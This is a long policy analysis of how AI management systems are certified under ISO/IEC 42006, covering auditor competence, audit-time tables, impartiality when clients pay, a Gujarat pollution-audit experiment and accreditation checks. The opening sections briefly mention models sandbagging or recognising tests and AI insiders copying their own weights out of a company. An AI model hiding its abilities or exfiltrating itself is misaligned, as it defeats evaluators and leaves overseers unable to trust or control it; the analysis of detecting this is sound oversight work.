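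Under the code, dangerous-capability evaluations should have internal validity, meaning that the result is accurate in the test setting. An assessor might ask whether the sample was large enough, whether test questions had leaked into the model's training data, and whether the testers had repeated the test with different prompts. The evaluations should also have external validity, meaning that the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The testers also need to have done enough elicitation, the technical work of drawing out everything the model can do. If a developer reports that its model failed at planning a virus experiment, a specialist will ask whether the testers gave the model the software tools that a real attacker would have.

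A model may also be sandbagging, or hiding its abilities, which the code classes as deception. Even accurate, well-kept test records would not show whether this has happened, so an assessor might compare results across many versions of a test or examine the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised the test.

Assessing safeguards and assessing security require different skills. To judge a filter that blocks requests about weapons, an assessor must know how people get around such filters. For security, the code describes a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It also covers insiders, including AI models that might copy their own weights out of the company. A state intelligence service could use far more people and money and place its own agents on the company's staff.

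Finally, somebody has to assess the developer's safety argument that the tests, safeguards and security together make a release acceptable. Even if each piece of evidence is sound, the conclusion may not follow, for example if the safeguards were tested on an earlier model.

The table below compares these tasks with clauses 7.1 and 7.2. "Required" means every audit team must have the skill. "Permitted" means a listed subject could include the skill if the certification body set its own criteria high enough. "Absent" means someone could know all the listed subjects well and still lack the skill. The boundaries between these categories are a matter of judgement.

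| Task | Nearest subject in the rules | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether the company followed its own risk process | Management systems, auditing, risk management | Required |
| Tracing a serious incident to a failure in the AIMS | The same skill, named directly | Required |
| Reading a dangerous-capability evaluation | Machine-learning methods; technical aspects of the audited activity | Permitted |
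| Judging whether a model hid its abilities | None | Absent |
| Judging safeguards against misuse | Annex A controls and their implementation | Permitted |
| Judging security against state attackers | Information security, where applicable | Permitted |
| Weighing a safety argument | Processes for assessing and reducing risk | Absent |

The required skills suit an ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit. For the other tasks, the certification body would have to choose to require more than the rules do.

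### Technical experts

In response to this table, defenders of accredited certification can fairly point out that the subjects in clause 7.1 are only a minimum, and that the certification body must match the team to the client. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires it to determine from the application what competence the audit needs and to appoint a team that has all of it. If a developer's biological evaluations were within the scope and the audit could not achieve its objectives without a biologist, the certification body would have to find one or turn the work down.

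It could do so through a technical expert, a specialist who advises the audit team. Technical experts do not have to meet the entry requirements for auditors. The certification body chooses them case by case, based on the team's needs and the audit's scope, so a virologist who has never worked in information technology could join for a single audit. An expert on models that hide their abilities could help plan the audit, tell the auditors which records to request, and explain what the records mean. In principle, a certification body could therefore assemble a team with every skill in the table.

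A technical expert may not act as an auditor. The expert works under an auditor's direction, and an auditor must accompany them. The certification body and the client must agree on the expert's role before the audit. The client may also ask for background information on each member of the team and object to an appointment. If the objection is valid, the certification body must change the team. A developer could reasonably refuse an expert who works for a competitor. It might also try to refuse one who has criticised it in public. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not define a valid objection.

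The restriction on acting as an auditor would matter most when the company disagreed with the expert. Suppose the virologist reads the transcripts of a biological evaluation and concludes that the testers gave up too early. The team leader, whose background is in information security, must decide whether this is a nonconformity and, if so, which requirement the company has breached. The company's scientists reply that the testing was thorough. The leader must then choose between the virologist and the scientists without being able to assess either argument alone. The virologist cannot record a finding if the leader sides with the company. If the leader sides with the virologist and the company still objects, the dispute goes to the certification body, where the person making the final decision may know less about the subject than the leader.

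A conscientious audit team leader would usually follow the expert's advice, and a reviewer with the right knowledge might question a report that ignored it. But ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not give the expert a vote or a separate section of the report, and the audit's result depends on how well a generalist understands and uses the advice.

Under the ban on outsourcing, a certification body could sign up one evaluator from METR, for instance, but could not hire METR to conduct the technical part of the audit with its own team and methods. The ban keeps responsibility for the audit with the certification body, but it also rules out the subcontracting and consortia that Brundage and colleagues recommend. A developer could commission METR separately and show the auditors the report, but then the developer would have chosen the tester.

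Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialty endorsements. If there were an endorsement for biological risk, a developer or regulator could check in advance whether an auditor had it, without relying on the application reviewer to recognise the need for that expertise.

Certification bodies could get some of the same benefit under the existing rules by training specialists as auditors. Someone with a degree, four years of work in information technology and a year of testing frontier models needs 24 hours of training and ten supervised audit days, about thirteen working days in total, to meet the main remaining requirements. They could then record findings, and could lead a team after taking part in three full audits. A virologist, however, would first need four years of work in information technology or data protection.

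## How audit time is calculated and whether it suffices

Even an audit team with the right specialists can miss a lot if it has only a few days at the company. Clause 9.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to give the team enough time and to calculate that time with the method in Annex A. The certification body counts the people who work on AI, identifies the company's role, looks up the number of audit days in a table and adjusts that number. One audit day is eight hours of one auditor's work.

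Annex A is binding, while Annex B offers optional guidance and worked examples. The Japanese Standards Association (JSA) has put online a draft of the national edition, *ＡＩマネジメントシステムの審査及び認証を提供する機関に対する要求事項*, which contains both annexes in full. Japan adopted the final edition, *AI マネジメントシステムの審査及び認証を提供する機関に対する要求事項* (JSA, 2026), on 20 August 2026. According to its preface, its technical content and structure are the same as those of ISO/IEC 42006:2025.

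### Headcount and role

The count covers everyone under the company's control who takes part in the life cycle of its AI systems, on all shifts. Contract staff count if they must follow the rules of the AIMS, and part-time staff count in proportion to their hours. The staff of outside service providers do not count.

A producer develops and deploys products that use AI, a provider supplies AI to others, and a user applies it. Providers and users get about two-thirds of a producer's audit days, and a company with several roles gets about a third more than a producer. These are some of the table's 23 rows:

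| People involved in the AI life cycle | Producer | Provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |
| 426–625 | 16.5 | 11 | 22 |
| 876–1,175 | 18.5 | 12.5 | 24.5 |
| 2,676–3,450 | 23 | 15.5 | 30.5 |
| 8,501–10,700 | 28 | 18.5 | 37.5 |

Above 10,700 people, the days continue to rise at the same rate. The figures are for the initial audit and include writing the report. They exclude travel and any time the auditors need to evaluate how the client has corrected nonconformities.

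The audit firm Sensiba publishes the rows up to 175 people, and its figures match JSA's. But Sensiba labels one column "developer or provider", while JSA labels it "provider". NABCB also uses the longer label, in a document that cites clause 9.1.5 instead of 9.1.4, so the label may come from an earlier draft. With 150 people in scope, a company that only develops AI would get nine days under the longer label, but 13 if the certification body treated it as a producer. The discrepancy doesn't affect most frontier developers, because they train models, sell access to them and use them, which puts them in the column for several roles.

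Sensiba also advises companies to include third-party vendors in the headcount, which Annex A does not require. Leaving them out could greatly lower the count at a frontier developer that outsources data labelling, computing or safety testing. IAF's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023) sets a broader rule for occupational safety audits. Certification bodies must count the staff of contractors and subcontractors whose work is under the client's control or influence and could affect its safety performance.

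The count can also be too high when many people do the same job. Under the equivalent standard for information security, a certification body may reduce the count for such groups, and in one case European Accreditation accepted a reduction from 144 people to 21, provided that the audit was still long enough. Annex A has no such rule, so if a developer employed 2,000 people to label data, all of them would count, although auditors could learn how they work from a few of them.

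Headcount is also a poor measure of how much work an AI company does. If a developer replaced half of its model testers with AI agents, the table would give it less audit time, even though the auditors would then have to check how well the agents tested. IAF lists a high level of automation as a reason to shorten quality and environmental audits, but does not allow this for occupational safety audits.

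### Adjusting the number of days

The certification body may not use the table on its own. Annex A requires it to consider five factors:

- the number of regulatory frameworks that apply within the scope
- the number of AI systems
- how many of those systems have high-risk or sensitive purposes, such as health care
- the number of contracts with third parties
- the number of controls in the statement of applicability.

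Annex A sets no amounts for these factors, but it directs certification bodies to allow extra time for the actual impact of the AI systems on people's health and safety, and to treat the final figure as a minimum. They must document their reasons for any deviation.

Annex B suggests two ways to make the adjustment. One adds days to the figure in the table:

| Factor | Suggested addition |
|---|---|
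| Each regulatory framework after the first | 1 day |
| Each AI system after the fifth | 1 to 2 days |
| Each additional type of AI system | 0.5 to 1 day |
| Each high-risk system or additional system with a sensitive purpose | 0.5 to 2 days |
| Each third-party contract after the fifth | 0.1 day, up to 2 days in total |
| Each control beyond those listed in ISO/IEC 42001 | 0.1 day, up to 2 days in total |

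The other method scores the complexity of the business and its AI systems, then adjusts the table's figure by a percentage. A simple business with simple systems could get 30 per cent less time, while a complex one could get twice as much.

One example in Annex B is a company with 10,500 employees that uses a single AI system to track their working hours and efficiency. Only 427 employees count toward the audit time, because the others have no part in the AI life cycle. The company starts at 11 audit days as a user of AI, and a second regulatory framework brings the total to 12. Another example, a five-person maker of medical devices, needs 10.3 days. It starts at 6.5 and gets 3.8 more for its extra regulatory frameworks, second type of AI, contracts and additional controls, but none for its one high-risk system.

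The possible severity of harm therefore has little effect on these calculations. Under the first method, a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would add two days at most. IAF's rules for environmental and occupational safety audits give more weight to hazards. The starting figure depends partly on the hazards of the client's industry, and a plant with enough dangerous substances to cause a major accident gets more time. A scheme for frontier AI could copy this by setting a higher starting figure for developers whose models have dangerous capabilities.

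### A company with 150 people in scope

Each year's surveillance should take about a third as long as the initial audit. Recertification should take at least two-thirds of the time that a new initial audit would need at that point, so a company that has grown gets a longer one. For a company that stays at 150 people and needs no adjustments, the first three-year cycle would require the following audit days:

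| Role | Initial audit | Two surveillance audits | Recertification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider or user | 9 | 6 | 6 | 21 |
| Producer | 13 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 30.3 |
| Several roles | 17.5 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 40.8 |

Later cycles have no initial audit, so the company with several roles would get about 23 days over three years. The certification body must add time to surveillance audits if the management system has changed.

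On-site work should normally make up at least 70 per cent of the calculated time, a figure based on experience with information security audits. For the initial audit of a company with several roles, this comes to a little over 12 days, or about six days for a team of two. IAF sets the figure at 80 per cent for quality, environmental and safety audits.

### A frontier developer with a narrow or wide scope

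An imaginary frontier developer with 5,000 employees and several roles could seek a certificate for one chatbot that it sells to businesses, or for the development and provision of all its models. The table below applies Annex B's first method to both cases. It assumes, as the annex's examples do, that the starting figure already covers one high-risk system.

| | Chatbot only | All models |
|---|---|---|
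| People in scope | 150 | 3,000 |
| Starting figure | 17.5 | 30.5 |
| Regulatory frameworks (2 or 4) | +1 | +3 |
| AI systems (1 or 8) | 0 | +3 to 6 |
| Types of AI system (1 or 3) | 0 | +1 to 2 |
| High-risk systems (1 or 4) | 0 | +1.5 to 6 |
| Third-party contracts (5 or 30) | 0 | +2 |
| Additional controls (0 or 20) | 0 | +2 |
| Initial audit, in days | 18.5 | 43 to 51.5 |
| Each year's surveillance, in days | About 6 | About 14 to 17 |

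The wide scope includes 20 times as many people but gets less than three times as many days. The narrow audit allows about an hour for each person in scope, and the wide one seven or eight minutes. It makes some sense for audit time to grow more slowly than headcount, since a large company often repeats the same process in many departments. It makes less sense if the 3,000 people include separate teams for biological evaluations, cybersecurity, model training and product safety, each with its own procedures.

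The narrow figure also depends on who counts as working on the chatbot. If the certification body includes the researchers who trained the underlying model, the headcount could rise from 150 to 1,000 and the starting figure from 17.5 to 24.5 days. There is a good argument for including them, because the scope must include all significant processes relevant to the AI system, but a developer that wanted a cheaper audit would have reason to object.

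Annex B's percentage method gives a different answer for the wide scope. The certification body rates the number of AI systems relative to the size of the organisation, and it could consider eight systems either few or many for 3,000 people. Assuming strict regulation and heavy reliance on suppliers, the audit would take about 34 to 46 days if it rated eight as few, and 37 to 61 if it rated eight as many. Two certification bodies could follow the guidance in good faith and quote 34 and 61 days for the same audit, although Annex A is meant to produce comparable and reproducible results.

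### Changes between annual audits

For AI systems that are high-risk or serve sensitive purposes, Annex A partly makes up for the long gaps between annual visits. It requires the certification body to agree with the client on additional surveillance, coordinated with the client's own monitoring. They may agree on extra audits, or on indicators that show when a system has changed in a way that affects the certification. When an indicator shows such a change, the certification body must assess whether further surveillance is needed.

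For a frontier developer, indicators could include a test result close to a threshold in its safety framework, or the release of a model trained with far more computing power than its predecessor. This is close to Brundage and colleagues' proposal that auditors state the conditions under which their conclusions hold. But the client supplies the data, and the certification body may decide that no further action is needed.

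If the developer wants to add a new line of models to its certificate, the certification body calculates the extra audit time from the number of people, controls and risks the new line adds. The minimum is half a day if the auditors do the work during a scheduled audit and one day if they make a separate visit.

### Whether a technical expert's time counts

ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes the hours of any team member not assigned as an auditor, including technical experts, from the audit time. ISO/IEC 42006 seems to include technical experts' hours, since the times in its Annex A relate to "the audit team and potential technical experts on site", according to NABCB's reproduction of the clause.

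The difference would matter if the 18.5-day chatbot audit needed a virologist for three days. If the virologist's time counts toward the 18.5 days, the price would change little, but the auditors could work 15.5 days, leaving three fewer for everything else. If it does not count, the auditors would work the full 18.5 days and the client would also have to pay for the virologist.

Excluding the expert's time is the safer interpretation, because ISO/IEC 42006 keeps the general rules on audit time in force and a certification body that does not count experts' time complies with both standards. But an expert then always adds to the cost of the audit and never shortens it, so a competitor that sees no need for a virologist can offer a lower price. Counting the expert's time would weaken the incentive to go without one, but it would leave less time for the auditors' own work, and an auditor would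 still have to accompany the virologist.

IAF's rules for quality, environmental and safety audits also exclude experts from the calculation of audit time, although IAF acknowledges that a day with a lead auditor and an expert is more effective than a day with an auditor alone. An accreditation body could resolve this by excluding experts' time and requiring a minimum number of expert days for certain clients. All certification bodies competing for a frontier developer's business would then have to include the same cost in their bids.

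### Remote and combined audits

Much of the evidence at a frontier developer is electronic, so auditors could examine a good deal of it remotely. In its risk analysis, the certification body must consider its own and the client's equipment, the client's sector, the type of audit, the competence of the people involved, the results of earlier remote audits and the scope of the certificate. The audit plan and report must state whether any of the work is remote. Annex A allows remote work to count in part towards on-site time but does not limit how much. NABCB also applies IAF's separate document on remote auditing.

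In occupational safety audits, IAF permits remote work only for reviewing documents and interviewing people. Auditors must visit the site to see how the company controls its processes and risks. A similar division would suit frontier AI. Auditors could interview managers and read committee minutes remotely, while inspecting the physical protection of model weights in person and reading dangerous test transcripts in a secure room.

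A certification body may combine an AIMS audit with an audit of another management system, such as one for information security. It must show that the combined audit still meets every requirement for AIMS certification and that combining the audits does not reduce audit quality. The report must make the AIMS findings easy to identify. The client may also combine the documentation for the two systems.

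A combined audit can save time when the same staff and procedures serve both management systems. Annex A includes no reduction for this, but NABCB applies IAF's document on integrated audits, under which the reduction depends on how closely the client has integrated its systems. At a frontier developer, both audits could use the same evidence on access to model weights but would share much less on biological evaluations. A reduction that was reasonable for the audit as a whole could therefore leave too little time for the most dangerous subject.

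### Sampling a system and testing a model

Reviews of frontier models probably involve much more work than these audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit, their least demanding level, would cost at least $300,000. Spread over the 18.5 days of the chatbot audit, that would be more than $16,000 a day, so they must have in mind many more days of work, or much more expensive experts and computing. Their estimate is rough, however, and is in dollars rather than audit days.

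The tasks also differ. Model testers spend much of their time on elicitation, and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report focused on one kind of risk. Certification auditors have to cover the whole management system, including its AI policy, impact assessments, suppliers and complaints.

Defenders of certification can therefore reply that audit time is meant for sampling a management system, not for retesting models. The company tests the models, and the auditors check that it has a reliable way of doing so.

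For that purpose, the time for the narrow scope looks adequate. About 13 of the 18.5 days would be on-site work. If the team spent a fifth of that time on the company's biological-weapons threshold, it would have around 21 hours. Two auditors could then interview the people who ran the evaluation, read the safety committee's minutes and follow several releases from test to decision, but they could not repeat the evaluation.

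Sampling works best for faults that occur often. If a developer made ten releases in a year and skipped the required test for five of them, a random sample of three would include at least one untested release 92 per cent of the time. If it skipped the test only once, the sample would include that release 30 per cent of the time. An occasional lapse may be tolerable in ordinary quality management, but a single untested release could cause a catastrophe. Since frontier developers release few models, the auditors could check the test records for all of them, which would probably take a few more hours.

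The wide scope is harder to defend. With 43 to 51.5 days for eight AI systems and 3,000 people, the team would have five or six days per system, and that time would also have to cover planning, report writing and everything the systems share. The certification body could allow more time, since Annex A sets only a minimum, but the team would mostly use the extra days to sample more records. A scheme that required outsiders to repeat the dangerous-capability tests would need a separate time calculation for that work, based on the number of models and the difficulty of the tests instead of the size of the staff.

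## Impartiality when the client pays the auditor

Even a competent audit team with enough time may hesitate to criticise a company that pays the team's employer. ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats payment by clients as a potential threat to impartiality, as ACCREDIA (2019), the Italian accreditation body, notes in its recommendations on applying the standard. The standard allows this payment but bans some other dealings between the certification body and its clients, and it requires the body to manage the remaining threats.

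### Bans and waiting periods

ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars a certification body, and any company it controls, from providing management-system consultancy, even to customers the body does not certify. Other companies in the same group may sell such advice, but if one of them has advised a client, the certification body should normally wait at least two years before certifying that client's system. It should wait just as long if it has carried out internal audits of the system. The waiting period also applies to individuals, so someone who helped a developer write its AIMS procedures should stay off that developer's audits for two years.

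ISO/IEC 42006 also bars certification bodies from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients about AI and related management systems, which rules out acting as a client's external data protection officer. The standard gives examples of what a certification body may and may not do, and NABCB reproduces them in its checklist.

| Service | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Teaching a public course with generic, publicly available information | Yes |
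| A visit before the audit solely to settle its scope and check that the client is ready | Yes |
| Pointing out an opportunity for improvement during an audit, without a specific solution | Yes |
| Company-specific advice | No |
| A rehearsal audit that justifies a shorter certification audit | No |
| Recommending a particular solution for the client's AI system or AIMS | No |
| An internal audit, even under the name "inspection" or "assessment" | No |

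The permission for public courses excludes in-house training. ACCREDIA is more lenient under the general standard and accepts customised courses if they have no connection with consultancy.

A harder case arises when a certification body also sells tests of how easily people can get around a model's safeguards. ACCREDIA accepts comparable services, such as simulated break-ins to computer systems, if the certification body manages the risk and proposes no specific solutions. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a report that only listed the successful attacks might be acceptable, but a developer would usually want advice on stopping them. The certification body's auditors might also have to judge later whether the developer tests its safeguards well, which would mean judging their own employer's work.

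The certification body must identify threats to its impartiality, document how it reduces them, and consult interested parties without letting any single interest dominate. These parties can include clients, clients' customers, regulators and consumer groups. Many certification bodies could meet the consultation requirement by forming a committee. A group worried about catastrophic risk could sit on such a committee, but it would advise on impartiality, not decide who gets a certificate. The certification body must publish its impartiality policy, but NABCB's checklist does not require it to publish the committee's advice.

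The insurance that ISO/IEC 42006 requires, which excludes product liability, must cover personal injury, property damage and financial loss.

### What the client still controls

The client chooses the certification body and negotiates the price. ACCREDIA does not interfere in pricing. It cites a European ruling on product certification, which treats fees as a purely commercial decision and notes that most clients get several quotes. A certification body may give one client a discount without justifying it, provided it applies the same certification process to everyone.

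The client can also object to particular auditors before an audit. If it dislikes a finding, it can appeal or move to another certification body. If the new body relies on the existing certificate, it must obtain evidence such as audit reports and records of how the client corrected nonconformities. A client that started again with a full initial audit might not have to show the old reports. It could also avoid unwelcome findings by never inviting a strict certification body to bid.

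The rules are stricter about individuals' interests. European Accreditation has ruled that a salesperson who earns a commission if a client passes may not take part in certifying that client. ACCREDIA forbids auditors and decision-makers from owning shares in the companies they certify, except insignificant holdings bought on the stock market. It admits that checking every auditor's shareholdings would take a lot of work and not be very effective, because auditors can easily transfer shares to someone else.

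A certification body may pay consultants for bringing it clients. ACCREDIA accepts this under conditions that IAF set in 2010, which include telling the client about the payment and examining the resulting certification decisions more closely. The consultant still has a reason to recommend certification bodies that pass its customers.

ACCREDIA also recommends that the same team carry out no more than three audits in a row at one organisation, or that the certification body add other checks if it cannot change the team. Three audits would take a new client from its initial audit through both surveillance visits. A new team at recertification might be less attached to the client, but the certification body would still want the client's business.

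### The experiment in Gujarat

The best test of changing this arrangement comes from pollution control in India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire and pay a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

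This system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their approval every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, some auditors were presumably inventing readings, since plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000.

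The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, which the researchers called back-checks.
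- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the back-checks earned more, from 35,000 rupees an audit for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported only 7 per cent of these plants as exceeding the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the back-checks showed that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives and not from a better selection of firms.

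About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed system than at the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

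The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They followed the plants for only two years and warn that the people doing the back-checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

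### How AI certification compares

Gujarat's auditors had a further conflict of interest. A companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), reports that the audit firms also worked as environmental consultants. Plants that hired a consultant paid about 34,000 rupees on average, more than they paid for an audit. The ban on consultancy removes this conflict from AI certification, but AI certification lacks several features of Gujarat's reformed system.

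| Feature | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system | ISO/IEC 42006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Plant | Researchers, at random | Client |
| Who pays | Plant | Central pool | Client |
| Price | Negotiated, often below cost | Fixed, above average cost | Negotiated, with rules on minimum audit time |
| Routine repetition of the auditor's work | No | 20 per cent of readings | Not required |
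| Pay for accuracy | No | In the second year | No |
| Auditors also sell consultancy | Yes | Yes | Banned |
| Who receives the report | Plant and regulator | Plant and regulator | Client |

The minimum audit time has part of the effect of Gujarat's fixed fee, because a certification body cannot win business by offering a one-day audit. The body can still charge a lower daily rate and send less experienced auditors. People outside the audit team make the initial certification decision, but they work for the same certification body as the auditors and depend on the same client's fees.

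The false reporting in Gujarat was unusually blatant, so we can't assume that 29 per cent of AI audits are false. The factory study by Short, Toffel and Hugill suggests a milder problem, since audit teams found only slightly fewer violations when the supplier paid. But all the teams worked for one large company with a reputation to protect.

Back-checks would also be harder to interpret, because a nonconformity, unlike a numerical pollution reading, often depends on judgement. If a second team checked the same ten model releases and found no records for two tests that the first team had reported as complete, somebody would have to explain why. But the two teams could honestly disagree about whether a biological evaluation was thorough enough.

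Random assignment would require someone with the power to impose it. A company that seeks ISO/IEC 42001 certification voluntarily could give up the certificate if it disliked its assigned auditor. A law could require developers to pay into a common fund and accept an assigned auditor, but under California's law on licensed verifiers, the company chooses and pays the verifier. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn about a client. At a frontier developer, it would make sense for an assignment to last the full three-year certification cycle.

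### Frontier developers as clients

Few companies train the most capable models, so a certification body that loses one of them as a client cannot easily find another. It would lose the fee and may also lose an advantage in selling audits to other organizations, because it could no longer advertise a famous AI company as a client.

The same certification body can sell such a client several audits. Schellman, which issued the certificates of Anthropic and AWS, describes itself as an accounting firm, an ISO certification body and an assessor under several security schemes, including those for payment cards and for cloud services used by the American government. Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* invites customers to bundle the audit with others for information security, cloud security and privacy. Frontier developers buy many such audits. OpenAI lists four ISO certifications for security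 and privacy and a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses a service company's controls, but does not say there who carried out the audits.

The impartiality rules allow these combinations because the other services are audits too, and ACCREDIA considers them acceptable. They can also improve audits, since a team that already knows how a developer protects its model weights needs less time to learn about it. But they raise the cost of a strict decision. Suppose a certification body earns $60,000 a year from a developer's ISO/IEC 42001 audit and $600,000 from other audits of the same developer. If it suspends the AI certificate and the developer moves all its audits elsewhere, the certification body loses $660,000 a year.

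The risk to impartiality depends on the size of the certification body. A company like BSI, with many clients in other industries, could survive losing a frontier developer, but a small specialist with three such clients might not, even if it understood the models much better. Brundage and colleagues want limits on an auditor's dependence on any one client, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets no maximum share of revenue that can come from one client. ACCREDIA accepts even a certification body with a single client if it manages the risk, but monitors it more closely and examines its accounts.

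The shortage of experts creates a similar difficulty for individuals. European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* describes certification bodies that use contracted auditors, most of whom also work as consultants. ISO has confirmed that a certification body may contract employees of a consultancy as auditors if it controls the risks and finds no conflict of interest. People who know how to test frontier models are likely to have worked for a developer, or to hope to. External auditors and technical experts must disclose any current or past relationship with a company they may audit. The two-year waiting period applies to advice on the management system, and it is less clear that it would exclude a biologist who had helped the developer being audited design a test.

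### Whether reputation keeps certifiers honest

Defenders of certification reply that a large certification body's other business is a reason to trust it, because the body would be foolish to risk thousands of clients for the sake of one. If it became known for selling easy certificates, its accreditation body could act against it, and all its other certificates would lose value. BSI advertises its three accreditations, presumably because customers care about them.

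The Gujarat data give this argument some support. *What Does Reputation Buy?* compares 17 audit firms working under the old system. Fifteen reported less pollution on average than the back-checks found, seven of them by a statistically significant margin, but a few firms were accurate. The more accurate firms also seemed to earn more. Audit fees were 12 per cent higher at the 75th percentile of accuracy than at the 25th, although with so few firms the difference was not statistically significant. Clients of the more accurate firms also received fewer costly penalties. The paper suggests that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide.

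A careful AI developer might choose a strict certification body for the same reason. But honest auditors in Gujarat occupied a niche in a market where most reports were too favourable, and the regulator, according to its head, knew which auditors were good and which were bad. An outsider who compares two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates has much less information, because neither contains the auditors' findings. If strict and lenient certification bodies issue certificates that look the same, a developer gains little by paying for a strict body.

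Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that reputation should work better in a market with few auditors. The market for frontier AI would probably be one. But they add that recent American experience suggests even very concentrated markets need regulatory oversight to keep reports reliable. They had in mind cases like the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the financial crisis.

Certification bodies could make the argument easier to test by publishing how often they refuse, suspend and withdraw certificates, and how many major and minor nonconformities they record per audit day. They already have most of these figures because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to keep records on every applicant and client, including those whose certificates they suspended or withdrew. The standard does not require them to publish totals. At present the public mostly hears what clients choose to announce,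 such as AWS's surveillance audit with no findings, and a client with many findings would have less reason to announce them.

A certification body can have a low refusal rate without being lenient, because clients can correct major nonconformities before the decision and badly prepared companies may withdraw after stage 1. There would also be too few frontier developers for their refusal or suspension rates to show much. If a certification body suspended 2 per cent of its certificates each year and treated its ten frontier clients like all the others, there would be an 82 per cent chance that it suspended none of the ten in a given year.

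Nonconformities are more common, so they would be more useful. An accreditation body could compare the findings at clients that buy one audit with those at similar clients that buy five, or check whether findings fall after a company changes certification body. It could do this without publishing anything that identified a developer. If the largest clients consistently had fewer findings, they might just be better run, so the accreditation body would need a second team to repeat some of their audits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

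## How national accreditation bodies check certification bodies

Accreditation bodies check a certification body by reading its procedures, visiting its office and watching some of its auditors at work. They do not normally repeat its audits. What they learn about the audit of a frontier developer therefore depends on which audits they watch and whether their assessors would recognise a poor audit.

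### From application to accreditation

ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021) describes the American process. A certification body first submits evidence that it meets basic requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1, then applies for accreditation for a particular standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB checks that it has competent assessors and experts available to assess the applicant, and announces the application on its website so that anyone can comment within 30 days. A group worried about catastrophic risk could use this period to ask how an applicant would staff an audit of a frontier developer, but ANAB and the applicant need to reply only if they consider it appropriate.

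An assessor then reviews the applicant's documents, comparing its manuals and procedures with the requirements. In India, NABCB assessors use a checklist on which they mark each clause "yes" or "no" and comment on it. The form has space for the dates of two rounds of replies. For the clause on technical areas, a certification body might cite a procedure that lists what auditors of natural language processing must know. An assessor could mark the clause "yes" without asking whether that knowledge would be enough to audit the developer of a model that could help somebody make a weapon. A stricter assessor could use another clause, which requires the certification body to show that its methods of evaluating competence are effective.

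For the office assessment, ANAB's assessors visit the certification body or examine its work remotely. By then, the certification body must have completed an internal audit and a management review, and have at least one complete client file, from the application to the certification decision and a draft certificate. The assessors can use the file to check how the certification body chose the audit team, calculated the audit time and reached its decision.

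ANAB then watches the applicant's auditors carry out both stages of a real audit, preferably at the same company. It sends one assessor for each auditor, not counting technical experts.

The assessors recommend whether to grant accreditation, but a subcommittee decides. It can read all the assessment reports, the nonconformities and the applicant's responses, and it may attach conditions. The applicant must first resolve every nonconformity. Accreditation lasts up to five years.

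### What the assessors see of a client's AI

Before a witnessed audit, the certification body gives ANAB a profile of the client, the audit plan and details of the auditors' competence. During the audit, ANAB's assessors listen to the interviews and can follow along as the auditors examine records. But they only observe and, under ANAB's manual, "cannot actively pursue an assessment trail".

If the auditors accept a one-page summary of a biological evaluation without asking for the transcripts, ANAB's assessors cannot request them from the developer. The assessors can question the auditors at a closing meeting and record a nonconformity against the certification body, but only if they realise that the summary was inadequate. They also have no independent access to material that the developer withholds from the auditors.

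| Step | What the accreditation body sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | The certification body's rules on competence, audit time and impartiality | How its auditors apply them |
| Office assessment | Client files, including audit reports and certification decisions | The client's staff and AI systems |
| Witnessed audit | What the auditors examine at one client | Anything they overlook or the client withholds |
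| Annual surveillance | More files and usually another witnessed audit | Most of the certification body's other audits |

After accreditation, ANAB normally witnesses audits every year for each standard. The assessor responsible for assessing the certification body selects them. If a certification body had 100 clients, including two frontier developers, and ANAB picked one audit a year at random, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of witnessing an audit of either developer in five years. The assessor could raise that chance by deliberately picking a frontier developer.

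ANAB may also attend a combined audit and assess only some of the standards it covers. For example, it could watch the information security part of a frontier developer's audit but not the AI part. Its assessors would still have to report any problem they noticed in another accredited programme.

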